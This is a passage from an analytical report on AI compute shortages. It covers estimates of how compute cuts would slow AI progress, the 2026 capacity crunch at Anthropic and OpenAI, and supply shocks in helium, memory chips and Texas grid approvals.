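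Moving chips from customers to research would help much more. If a developer that spent half its compute on research lost nine-tenths of its total, it could put all the remaining chips into research. That would give it a fifth of its former research compute, and the slowdown would be about 3.5-fold instead of 6-fold. But it would have no chips left to serve customers, so few developers could do this for long.

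Treating training as one continuous run makes the estimate too low. Developers sometimes start again from scratch, for example to use a new model architecture, and the new run has to build up its effective compute from zero. With the same algorithms, a training run that took six months would take five years on a tenth of the chips. If important advances require a fresh start, the real slowdown could be well above sixfold.

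Some algorithms also work best at large scale. Josephson measures an algorithm by its compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means that a developer can reach the same training error with half the compute. Three well-known improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 on a small model, while improvements that depend on large amounts of compute can give gains of 10 to 50 or more. A developer forced into much smaller training runs might lose part of those larger gains. Its software efficiency would then fall on the day of the cut, although the analysis assumes that it stays the same.

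Other omissions make the model overstate the slowdown. A developer with few chips and plenty of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the model leaves this out. The analysis also ignores other developers. If only one company lost its chips, it could copy methods that its rivals had already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to riding behind the lead cyclist, which takes less energy because there is less wind.

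The AI Futures Model is a weak basis for the sixfold estimate. Its makers warn that only some of its parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo, one of the makers, trusts it less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff will begin, and the sixfold estimate is mainly about takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses only 8. The slowdown factor is still more robust than the dates, because it depends mostly on λ and β, and much of what makes the dates uncertain affects both sides of the comparison equally.

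### From a slowdown to a delay

The factor of 6 excludes the slowdown from freezing compute, which can be large, because compute is frozen on both sides of the comparison. In one run of the AI Futures Model, with parameters that put the Automated Coder in 2030 by default, all growth in training and experiment compute stopped at the start of 2027. The Automated Coder then arrived in 2039, twelve years after the freeze instead of three. If a tenfold cut in compute also made progress five times slower, those twelve years would become about sixty.

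The sixty-year figure comes largely from assuming that compute never grows again. Hardly any shortage would last that long, so the figure is not a sensible forecast. If compute instead resumed growing 3.4-fold a year from the lower level, it would stay 1.9 years behind the developer's plan. With compute as the only input, the developer's progress would eventually settle about 1.9 years behind schedule too.

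ChinaTalk argues on similar grounds that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and fall behind less than people expect. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so even a large cut sets a developer back only a few steps. This fits with the sixfold slowdown if the developer can keep adding chips after the cut. A developer that can't falls further behind each year. The delay also depends on how soon the lost compute returns, since the developer may meanwhile have found better algorithms that it lacked the chips to use.

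The length of the delay also depends on when the shortage begins. When compute stopped growing at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived about 2.2 years after growth stopped, compared with 1.2 years had growth continued. The delay was only a year because the developer had already accumulated more chips and had less far to go. Another simulation, based on the same approach to software efficiency, removed 90% of the leading developer's present and future compute and added an attack on the chip supply chain. This delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by only six months when the attack came near the end of the final training run, because the developer had already done most of the training.

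## The capacity crunch of 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both models of a compute cut leave out customers, but customer demand made compute scarce in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, kept all their chips and received more, but demand for their products grew faster than their supply of chips. Each company had to decide how to split the shortfall between users and research.

### How demand outran capacity

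The surge came from agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks such as writing software. An agent can use far more tokens on one job than a chatbot uses to answer a question. Traffic through OpenAI's API, which mostly businesses use to reach its models, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. At that pace, traffic would grow six- to ninefold in a year. The token counts come from *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

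Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. That month, while announcing a new contract with Amazon, the company acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. Its API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, or about 23 hours of outages. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, or 13 minutes of outages over the same period. David Hsu, who runs the software platform Retool, thought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the best model for businesses, but he moved his company's agent to an OpenAI model because Anthropic's service kept failing.

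The hourly price of renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to an index from the data provider Ornn. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had already raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and begun asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. The head of Vultr, another cloud company, blamed slow data centre construction and said buyers had claimed all the power available through 2026.

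Anthropic ran short of compute partly because it buys most of it 12 to 18 months ahead, so by the spring of 2025 it would have ordered much of what it used in early 2026. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Few planners would have ordered enough compute for thirtyfold growth. Lennart Heim, a compute researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, points out that a company that builds too much spends huge sums on idle capacity.

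Investors had also rewarded caution. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), OpenAI's heavy spending on compute reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic gained a reputation for discipline. But the spending left OpenAI with more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic significantly less.

### What each company cut

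The companies confirmed most of the cuts in the table below. They were less open about their reasons.

| Cut | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tighter limits from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, from late March | Anthropic announced the change | How tight: some users said they hit a five-hour limit in 20 minutes |
| Anthropic: a lower default setting for how Claude thinks | Boris Cherny, head of the coding tool Claude Code, said so | A shortage as the reason |
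| Anthropic: no use of flat-rate subscriptions through some outside tools, such as OpenClaw | Cherny said Anthropic was giving priority to users of its own products and API | How much compute this saved |
| OpenAI: closure of the video generator Sora, with the app going in April and the API in September | OpenAI announced the closure | The Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI did this partly to free compute for coding and business products |
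| OpenAI: charges by the token for businesses using its coding tool Codex, from early April | OpenAI changed its billing | A shortage as the reason |
| OpenAI: projects not pursued | Finance chief Sarah Friar said so in a public interview | Which projects |

Friar made the clearest admission when she spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". Other companies also rationed use. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that GitHub cited rapid growth and intensive use when it limited its coding assistant Copilot in April, and that the coding tool Windsurf had introduced daily and weekly quotas in March.

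Subscribers felt the limits most because they pay a flat rate. Heim explained that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily as average costs the provider about ten times as much, whereas equally heavy use of email adds little cost. A provider can charge heavy AI users by the token, limit their use, or steer them to a smaller model. Heim thought the companies preferred limits to higher prices because everyone would still get some access.

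Limiting use at peak hours also saves more compute than cutting the same number of tokens evenly across the day. Demand from users peaks while people are awake, but training runs day and night, so a company that lowers the peak can reserve fewer chips for users and give the rest to research. Anthropic temporarily doubled allowances outside peak hours for the same reason.

The tightest limits lasted about six weeks. In May, Anthropic rented capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, data centres that belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The price was $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). On 6 May, Anthropic lifted the peak-hour reductions for some subscribers and doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code, according to a post on anintent, a weak source that credits Axios and CoinDesk.

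SpaceX had data center capacity to rent out because its AI business had moved its main training work to Colossus II, according to a Mirae Asset report covered by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could therefore get, within weeks, capacity that would have taken a year or two to build.

### How chips become tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to work out whether compute was running short worldwide. It first estimated how many tokens per second all the Blackwell chips delivered by the end of 2025 could produce if they were serving users.

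A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the model's weights and the stored results from memory. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate, while decoding speed depends mainly on how fast their memory delivers data.

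Epoch AI based its estimate on Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the details of their own models. Kimi's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read all the weights in about 0.87 milliseconds. Each token requires one such reading, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.87 seconds.

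Many users can share each reading, which makes serving affordable. With an input of 8,000 tokens, each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. The chips can do both kinds of work at once, so the slower one sets the pace:

time to serve B users = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B) milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. A rack produces more tokens as more users share it, up to that number. Beyond it, the chips are already calculating as fast as they can, so extra users only slow each other down. The rack's maximum output is 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

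Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 measured runs and concluded that chips in real systems reach only about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Its final estimate was about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Nvidia had sold 27,000 of these racks, enough for about 11 billion tokens a second. Another 21,000 racks of a faster type supply the rest of the 20 billion in the table.

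| Input per request | World output from Blackwell chips, tokens a second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens, a long agent session | 500 million |

An input 16 times as long cuts a chip's output fortyfold. The model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones, so the amount of calculation grows roughly with the square of the input's length, and the stored results take longer to fetch. The same chips can therefore produce far fewer tokens when users switch from chatbots to agents, which take longer inputs. This explains how a shortage could develop so quickly while the number of chips was still rising.

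Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Two measures of demand, Google's token count and an estimate of the world total by the research firm Exponential View, both grew about tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

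These ranges are too wide to tell when a worldwide shortage would begin. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply in about four and a half months at the high end of the range and in just over three years at the low end. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, demand at the high end is already eight times supply.

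Epoch AI also doesn't know how large the models behind the token counts are. Much of the tenfold growth could come from small models that need few chips. Better models complicate the comparison too, since they do old tasks with less compute but also attract new uses. Treating every Blackwell chip as a serving chip overstates supply, because developers use many of them for research. But leaving out other chips understates it, since Blackwell accounts for only about 40% of the world's computing power.

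Even by Exponential View's count, the world had enough chips in early 2026 to serve everyone at short and medium input lengths. But Epoch AI's separate study of who uses AI compute found that most of them probably belonged to companies other than the frontier developers. Anthropic at first lacked access to existing chips, which is why a single contract could relieve its shortage.

### Research or customers

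A developer can also shift chips from its own researchers to its users. Heim, citing recent reports, said that about 60% of the companies' compute went to research and development. The table covers Anthropic in more detail, using figures and estimates from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Anthropic's spending on compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
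|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

During the half-year in which Anthropic rationed customers' access, it spent about five times as much on compute for research and internal use as a year earlier, but only 2.3 times as much on compute for paying customers. The figures measure spending rather than chips, and internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute. Even so, a shift this large suggests that Anthropic protected research from the shortage.

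The model behind the sixfold slowdown also gives a rough estimate of how much the opposite choice would have slowed research. To double the compute for paying customers, Anthropic would have had to take about 40% of its research compute. By that model, research would have slowed by a factor of about 1.5 in the long run and slightly more at first, so the company would have lost a little more than two months of progress over six months. If it had instead given all of its paying customers' compute to research, progress would have sped up by about 30%, but the company would have had almost no revenue.

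A developer that prioritizes serving customers over training can also earn more and buy more chips later. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because customers competed for capacity whose cost hardly changed with demand. Moving chips from training to serving customers might therefore have delayed the next model but sped up a later one.

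But customers also want the newest models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest reported quarter. A developer that cut research to serve more people could soon see demand for its models fall. Developers therefore have an incentive to keep research going during a short crunch and let users wait.

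### Whether frontier progress slowed

There is no visible slowdown in the capability trend. Epoch AI's figures put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026. The best score rose at 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and at about 14 points a year from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra in September.

Anthropic also kept releasing new models. Its best model for business was Opus 4.6 when Hsu complained about the outages in April. By September it had released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5.

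This is weak evidence that the crunch did no harm. If progress had been 10% slower between April and September, the best score would have been less than one point lower, which is too little for the index to show reliably. Any damage would also take time to appear. An experiment that OpenAI dropped in March might have improved a model due in 2027, and nobody outside the company knows which projects Friar was referring to.

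Users lost access to Sora, had hours of outages, and got less use of the best models for the same subscription. The shortage affected deployment within weeks, but any effect on AI timelines was too small to measure.

### The position in late October 2026

On 26 October Anthropic made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". By then it had agreed to expand its SpaceX rental from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion, a sign that the capacity it added in May had not been enough.

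Other signs suggest the pressure had eased. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion, so growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi instead blames the slowdown on a run of less popular models, mentions claims of a seasonal lull, and expects growth to recover.

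Prices also fell. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A shortage alone should raise prices, and Epoch AI had predicted in May that tokens from large models would become more expensive. Intense competition and lower serving costs probably pushed prices down instead. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, without reducing its margins.

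Anthropic had meanwhile dropped its caution about buying compute. Its minimum purchase commitments, leaving out equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026. Tom's Hardware lists the contracts that Anthropic has disclosed:

| Supplier | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | about $161 billion | five-year leases, some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 |
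| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
| SpaceX's AI business | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029, full capacity due in December 2026 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 |
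| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 |
| AMD | expected to exceed $20 billion | first capacity in 2027 |

The sum is roughly $800 billion. Other published totals are lower. Yeni Şafak's total is at least $417 billion, which excludes contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the public filing contains no total and that estimates mix firm obligations with spending that may never happen.

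Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX would be the easiest to lose. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At full capacity the contracts will cost $9.3 billion a quarter. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that all of Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic will therefore depend heavily on SpaceX, which trains a competing model, Grok, and could take back its chips in three months. Buying tens of thousands of replacement chips usually takes about six months, and housing them can take longer.

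Anthropic also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, could put their own computing needs first. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, it adds that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large data centre. Its main protection is software that assigns work to four families of chips, so it can move some jobs when one supplier fails. In September it began leasing sites and equipment of its own, under a programme named Anthropic Direct, to depend less on its rivals.

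After its shortage of chips, Anthropic could end up with more than it needs. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in the second quarter. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic could use the spare chips for research, which might speed up progress for as long as it could pay the rent on them. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for a while.

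## The upstream shocks of 2026: helium, memory and electricity

Anthropic and OpenAI ran short of compute in early 2026 because customer demand grew faster than planned. The industry also faced three problems further up the supply chain that year. War cut off about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories can't run without. Memory makers couldn't keep up with orders for AI servers, and Texas stopped approving grid connections for large data centres. By late November, the loss of helium had not visibly reduced chip output. The memory shortage looked likely to last for years, even though no accident had caused it.

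### The loss of a third of the world's helium

Energy companies separate helium from natural gas. In 2025 Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium, all at one gas complex, Ras Laffan, and shipped nearly all of its exports through the Strait of Hormuz.

At the end of February 2026, Iran's war with the United States and Israel closed the strait to most commercial shipping. Iranian missiles and drones also struck Ras Laffan. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the strikes to 28 February, but CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* puts them in March. On 2 March the state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure, a notice that events outside its control prevent it from meeting its contracts.

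Reopening the strait and repairing the plant will take different lengths of time. Qatar said that the damage had cut its yearly helium exports by 14% and that repairs might take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, so the damage removes only about 5% of world supply, and the rest of the loss comes from the closed strait. That is why the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth could say in October, in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), that the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait opened. He may be too optimistic, since reporters have not been told how badly the strikes damaged the helium equipment at Ras Laffan.

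### What helium does in a fab

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, the thin silicon discs on which they build chips. Wafers heat up as machines etch them or fire atoms into them, and even a fraction of a degree can change where those atoms end up. Helium carries heat away quickly and doesn't react with anything on the wafer. It also cools the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Engineers use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through holes too small for other gases, and to carry reactive chemicals to the wafer when they deposit thin films.

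At Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, 40 to 50% of the machines use helium, and the company's president told CBS News that production would stop without it. Neon could replace helium for some of the cooling, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

### Who depended on Qatar, and what protected them

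Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced logic and memory chips, were badly exposed to the loss of Qatari helium. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar. In the spring, Tom's Hardware warned that fabs were weeks away from being affected.

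Chipmakers had some helium in stock. One consultant estimated that they could store about six weeks' supply, while a Taiwanese researcher thought TSMC had enough for several months. Cargoes already at sea added a little more. Larger stocks are hard to build because helium travels as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils. Most containers hold it for 35 to 48 days before too much escapes. Some suppliers keep reserves in underground salt caverns, but the US government sold off its own reserve in 2024.

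Long contracts protected buyers less than they might have expected, because force majeure clauses let suppliers deliver less than they promised. The American gas company Airgas told one customer that it would supply at most half the usual amount, at a higher price. Recycling could eventually help more, as several Chinese firms are developing systems that recover up to 98% of the helium a fab uses, but few fabs could install such equipment during a crisis.

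The biggest help to chipmakers was that other users could go without helium. The chip industry consumes only about a fifth of the world's helium, so the two-thirds that remained on the market was more than three times what chipmakers needed. They could pay high prices, and gas suppliers usually serve them before most other customers. Spot prices, which buyers pay outside long contracts, tripled. A University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium in cancer drug research was offered half of what it had used the year before and had to decide which machines to give up.

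American exports rose by 70%. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Asian chipmakers had largely replaced their main supplier in about four months.

The new arrangement has its own weak points. Most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming. Russia also restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026).

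### Whether chip output fell

The table compares early expectations with results for the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's figures come from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, SK Hynix's from Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), Samsung's from The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), and Nvidia's from Nvidia itself.

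| Company | Early expectation | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | The company expected no notable impact | Revenue of $46.7 billion, up 41% in a year |
| SK Hynix | The company saw "almost no chance" of being affected | Revenue up 328% in a year |
| Samsung | South Korean officials warned that a long shortage would hurt the country's chip output | Forecast a rise of more than 780% in operating profit |
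| Nvidia | An analyst thought a shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips | Data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year |

Nvidia's results came late enough to help test whether the helium shortage had stopped chip production. If a fab had used up a six-week supply of helium and stopped in mid-April, shipments of finished chips would have fallen from about August, because logic dies take around 16 weeks to reach a finished product. Nvidia's sales were still growing in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

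Memory makers' revenue is a much weaker guide to output, because prices rose so steeply. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. More helium might have allowed shipments to rise further, but SK Hynix attributes its limited memory supply to difficult manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build fabs.

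TSMC's results are better evidence. Its revenue beat its own forecast for the quarter, and it expected even higher revenue in the fourth. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption as of the end of July. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One of Polar's three helium suppliers rationed deliveries, but Polar was still planning to double its capacity.

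There is also little sign that chipmakers saved helium for AI chips by making fewer of other kinds. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose 22% from the second quarter to the third, and its smartphone revenue rose 10%, though part of the smartphone rise may be seasonal, since many new phones go on sale in the autumn. Nvidia's graphics business grew 25% from one quarter to the next. Phone and PC makers did lose memory supplies to AI companies in 2026, but not helium.

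### Why AI chips need so much memory

An AI chip rereads the model's weights for every token it generates, so slow memory would leave much of the chip idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor, is a stack of 8 or 12 layers of DRAM. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM, partly to store intermediate results for long inputs.

The same three companies make most of the world's HBM and conventional DRAM, and they can shift some capacity from DRAM for phones to memory for AI servers. This gives AI companies a buffer, even though they already use almost all of the world's HBM.

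The shortage arose because demand outgrew supply. Based on Counterpoint's figures, average revenue per unit of DRAM shipped was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier, partly because expensive HBM made up more of the shipments. The next table shows changes in contract prices, as estimated by the research firm TrendForce. The increases for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), and the forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column compounds the increases.

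| Quarter | Change in DRAM price | Price if the first quarter of 2026 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about +80% | 180 |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% | 252 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10 to 15% | 277 to 290 |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5 to 10% | 291 to 319 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3 to 8% | 300 to 344 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0 to +5% | 300 to 361 |
| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0 to +5% | 300 to 380 |

Prices are rising more slowly, but TrendForce does not expect them to fall before 2028. This slowdown does not mean that the shortage is easing. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), long contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, and PC and phone makers can barely afford to pay more.

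### Why supply can't catch up quickly

C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, says that building a new fab takes two to three years and that "there are no shortcuts". TSMC had about 25 construction projects under way in October, but an extra logic-chip fab that it announced that month will not start mass production until the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

The suppliers have also increased their investment much less than their customers have. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, compared about 50 makers of chips, servers and other equipment with five cloud companies. Since 2024 the cloud companies had tripled their capital spending, to more than $750 billion a year, while the suppliers had raised theirs by half. A supplier that builds too much may have to pay for idle factories for years.

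New fabs may add less memory than they once did. SK Hynix explained to investors that HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory, and that each finer production process adds less output than the last (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

In its third-quarter results, SK Hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. It told investors that customers wanted more than twice what it could deliver and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, though the 2029 claim also includes orders that customers were still negotiating. SK Hynix gains when buyers and shareholders believe memory is scarce, and its shares rose 11% that day. Its signed long-term agreements with 14 customers are stronger evidence, and they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

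Forecasts of DRAM supply for the coming months conflict. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to keep growing, and SK Hynix expects to sell about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Han's sources may be referring only to the memory left over for buyers without long contracts.

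### How the memory shortage could slow AI

SK Hynix expects the amount of DRAM sold worldwide to grow by around 25% in 2027, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If AI's memory needs grew as fast as its computing power, AI's share of all DRAM would have to double in a year. That could happen once or twice at most, depending on the current share. After that, AI developers would have to accept slower growth or use less memory for each unit of computing power.

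Memory makers are already moving capacity towards AI. According to TrendForce's analysis in Financiarul's *Serverele AI împing în sus prețurile memoriilor* (2026), they prioritize servers because demand is stronger and profits are higher. Phone makers have had to change their production plans as their stocks of cheaper memory run out. PC makers still received their contracted amounts in 2026 but could face larger cuts in 2027.

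AI companies are also looking for ways to use less memory. Nvidia was reportedly considering 8 layers of HBM instead of 12 for a future chip, Rubin Ultra. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM could equip up to 50% more chips. The gain in useful work would probably be smaller than 50%, because total memory would stay the same. A chip with less memory can store intermediate results for fewer users at once, and a large model has to be spread over more chips. SK Hynix says layers with more capacity could make up for much of the loss.

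High prices can slow AI even when a buyer gets all the memory it wants. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and storage chips will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expects their total spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If they spent 100 in 2025, the forecast works out as follows:

| Year | Total | Memory and storage | Everything else |
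|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 198 | 93 | 105 |
| 2027 | 297 | 202 | 95 |

On this forecast, cloud companies would spend about 9% less on processors, buildings and power equipment in 2027 than in 2026, even though their total budgets would grow by 50%. SK Hynix expects cloud spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027, but if memory took the forecast share of budgets, 60% growth would still leave slightly less for everything else than in 2026. Better processors could give cloud companies more computing for the same money, but it would be hard to sustain the usual growth in compute this way. The forecast may also be wrong about how much buyers are willing to pay for memory.

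Nvidia's sales showed no such slowdown by November. Its data centre revenue had grown by 21% in a single quarter. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase in commitments mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Such contracts protect the largest buyers' supply but leave less memory for other buyers.

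### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the power grid. The same day ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines that use 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. It also paused Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new users. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres.

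The 75-megawatt threshold exempts small sites. A 75-megawatt site can run about 37,500 chips, at roughly 2,000 watts per chip including its share of the site's other power use. The pause therefore covers new sites of the size that frontier developers want for training.

Many news reports gave the size of ERCOT's queue, which held more than 1,800 requests for over 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Most of those projects will probably never exist. In September ERCOT sorted projects that wanted to be in Batch Zero:

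| ERCOT's decision | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, conditionally accepted | 204 | 66.4 gigawatts |
| Second tier, for further study | 158 | 127.9 gigawatts |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 gigawatts |

Only about 13% of the power in this table belongs to the top tier. That is still a lot, because the largest AI data centre operating in September used less than one gigawatt.

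Only part of the freeze has ended. The environmental agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, after ERCOT finished gathering information on how the projects would affect local communities. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. By then the pause will have lasted four and a half months.

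Projects may also face higher costs after the pause. The commission's staff have proposed a standard contract that would require data centres to pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and commit to a minimum bill.

### Local opposition and on-site power

Other governments and communities have tried to stop data centres. Legislators in Maine voted in April to ban new sites above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the ban. Lawmakers in more than ten other American states were considering similar measures. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025. Residents often worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills.

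A local ban moves some projects elsewhere, so the $156 billion doesn't measure lost compute. A developer that loses a site in one county may build in the next, but it loses the time it spent on permits and design and may get a worse grid connection.

Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power, usually with gas. A site that never connects to the Texas grid doesn't need ERCOT's approval. But the September order covered all permits for data centre projects, whatever their source of power, so for eight weeks developers couldn't avoid it by generating power on site. A very large power plant also takes two or three years to build. Abbott wants data centres to supply their own power, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026), so future state law may favour this approach.

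### Stopped approvals and power cuts

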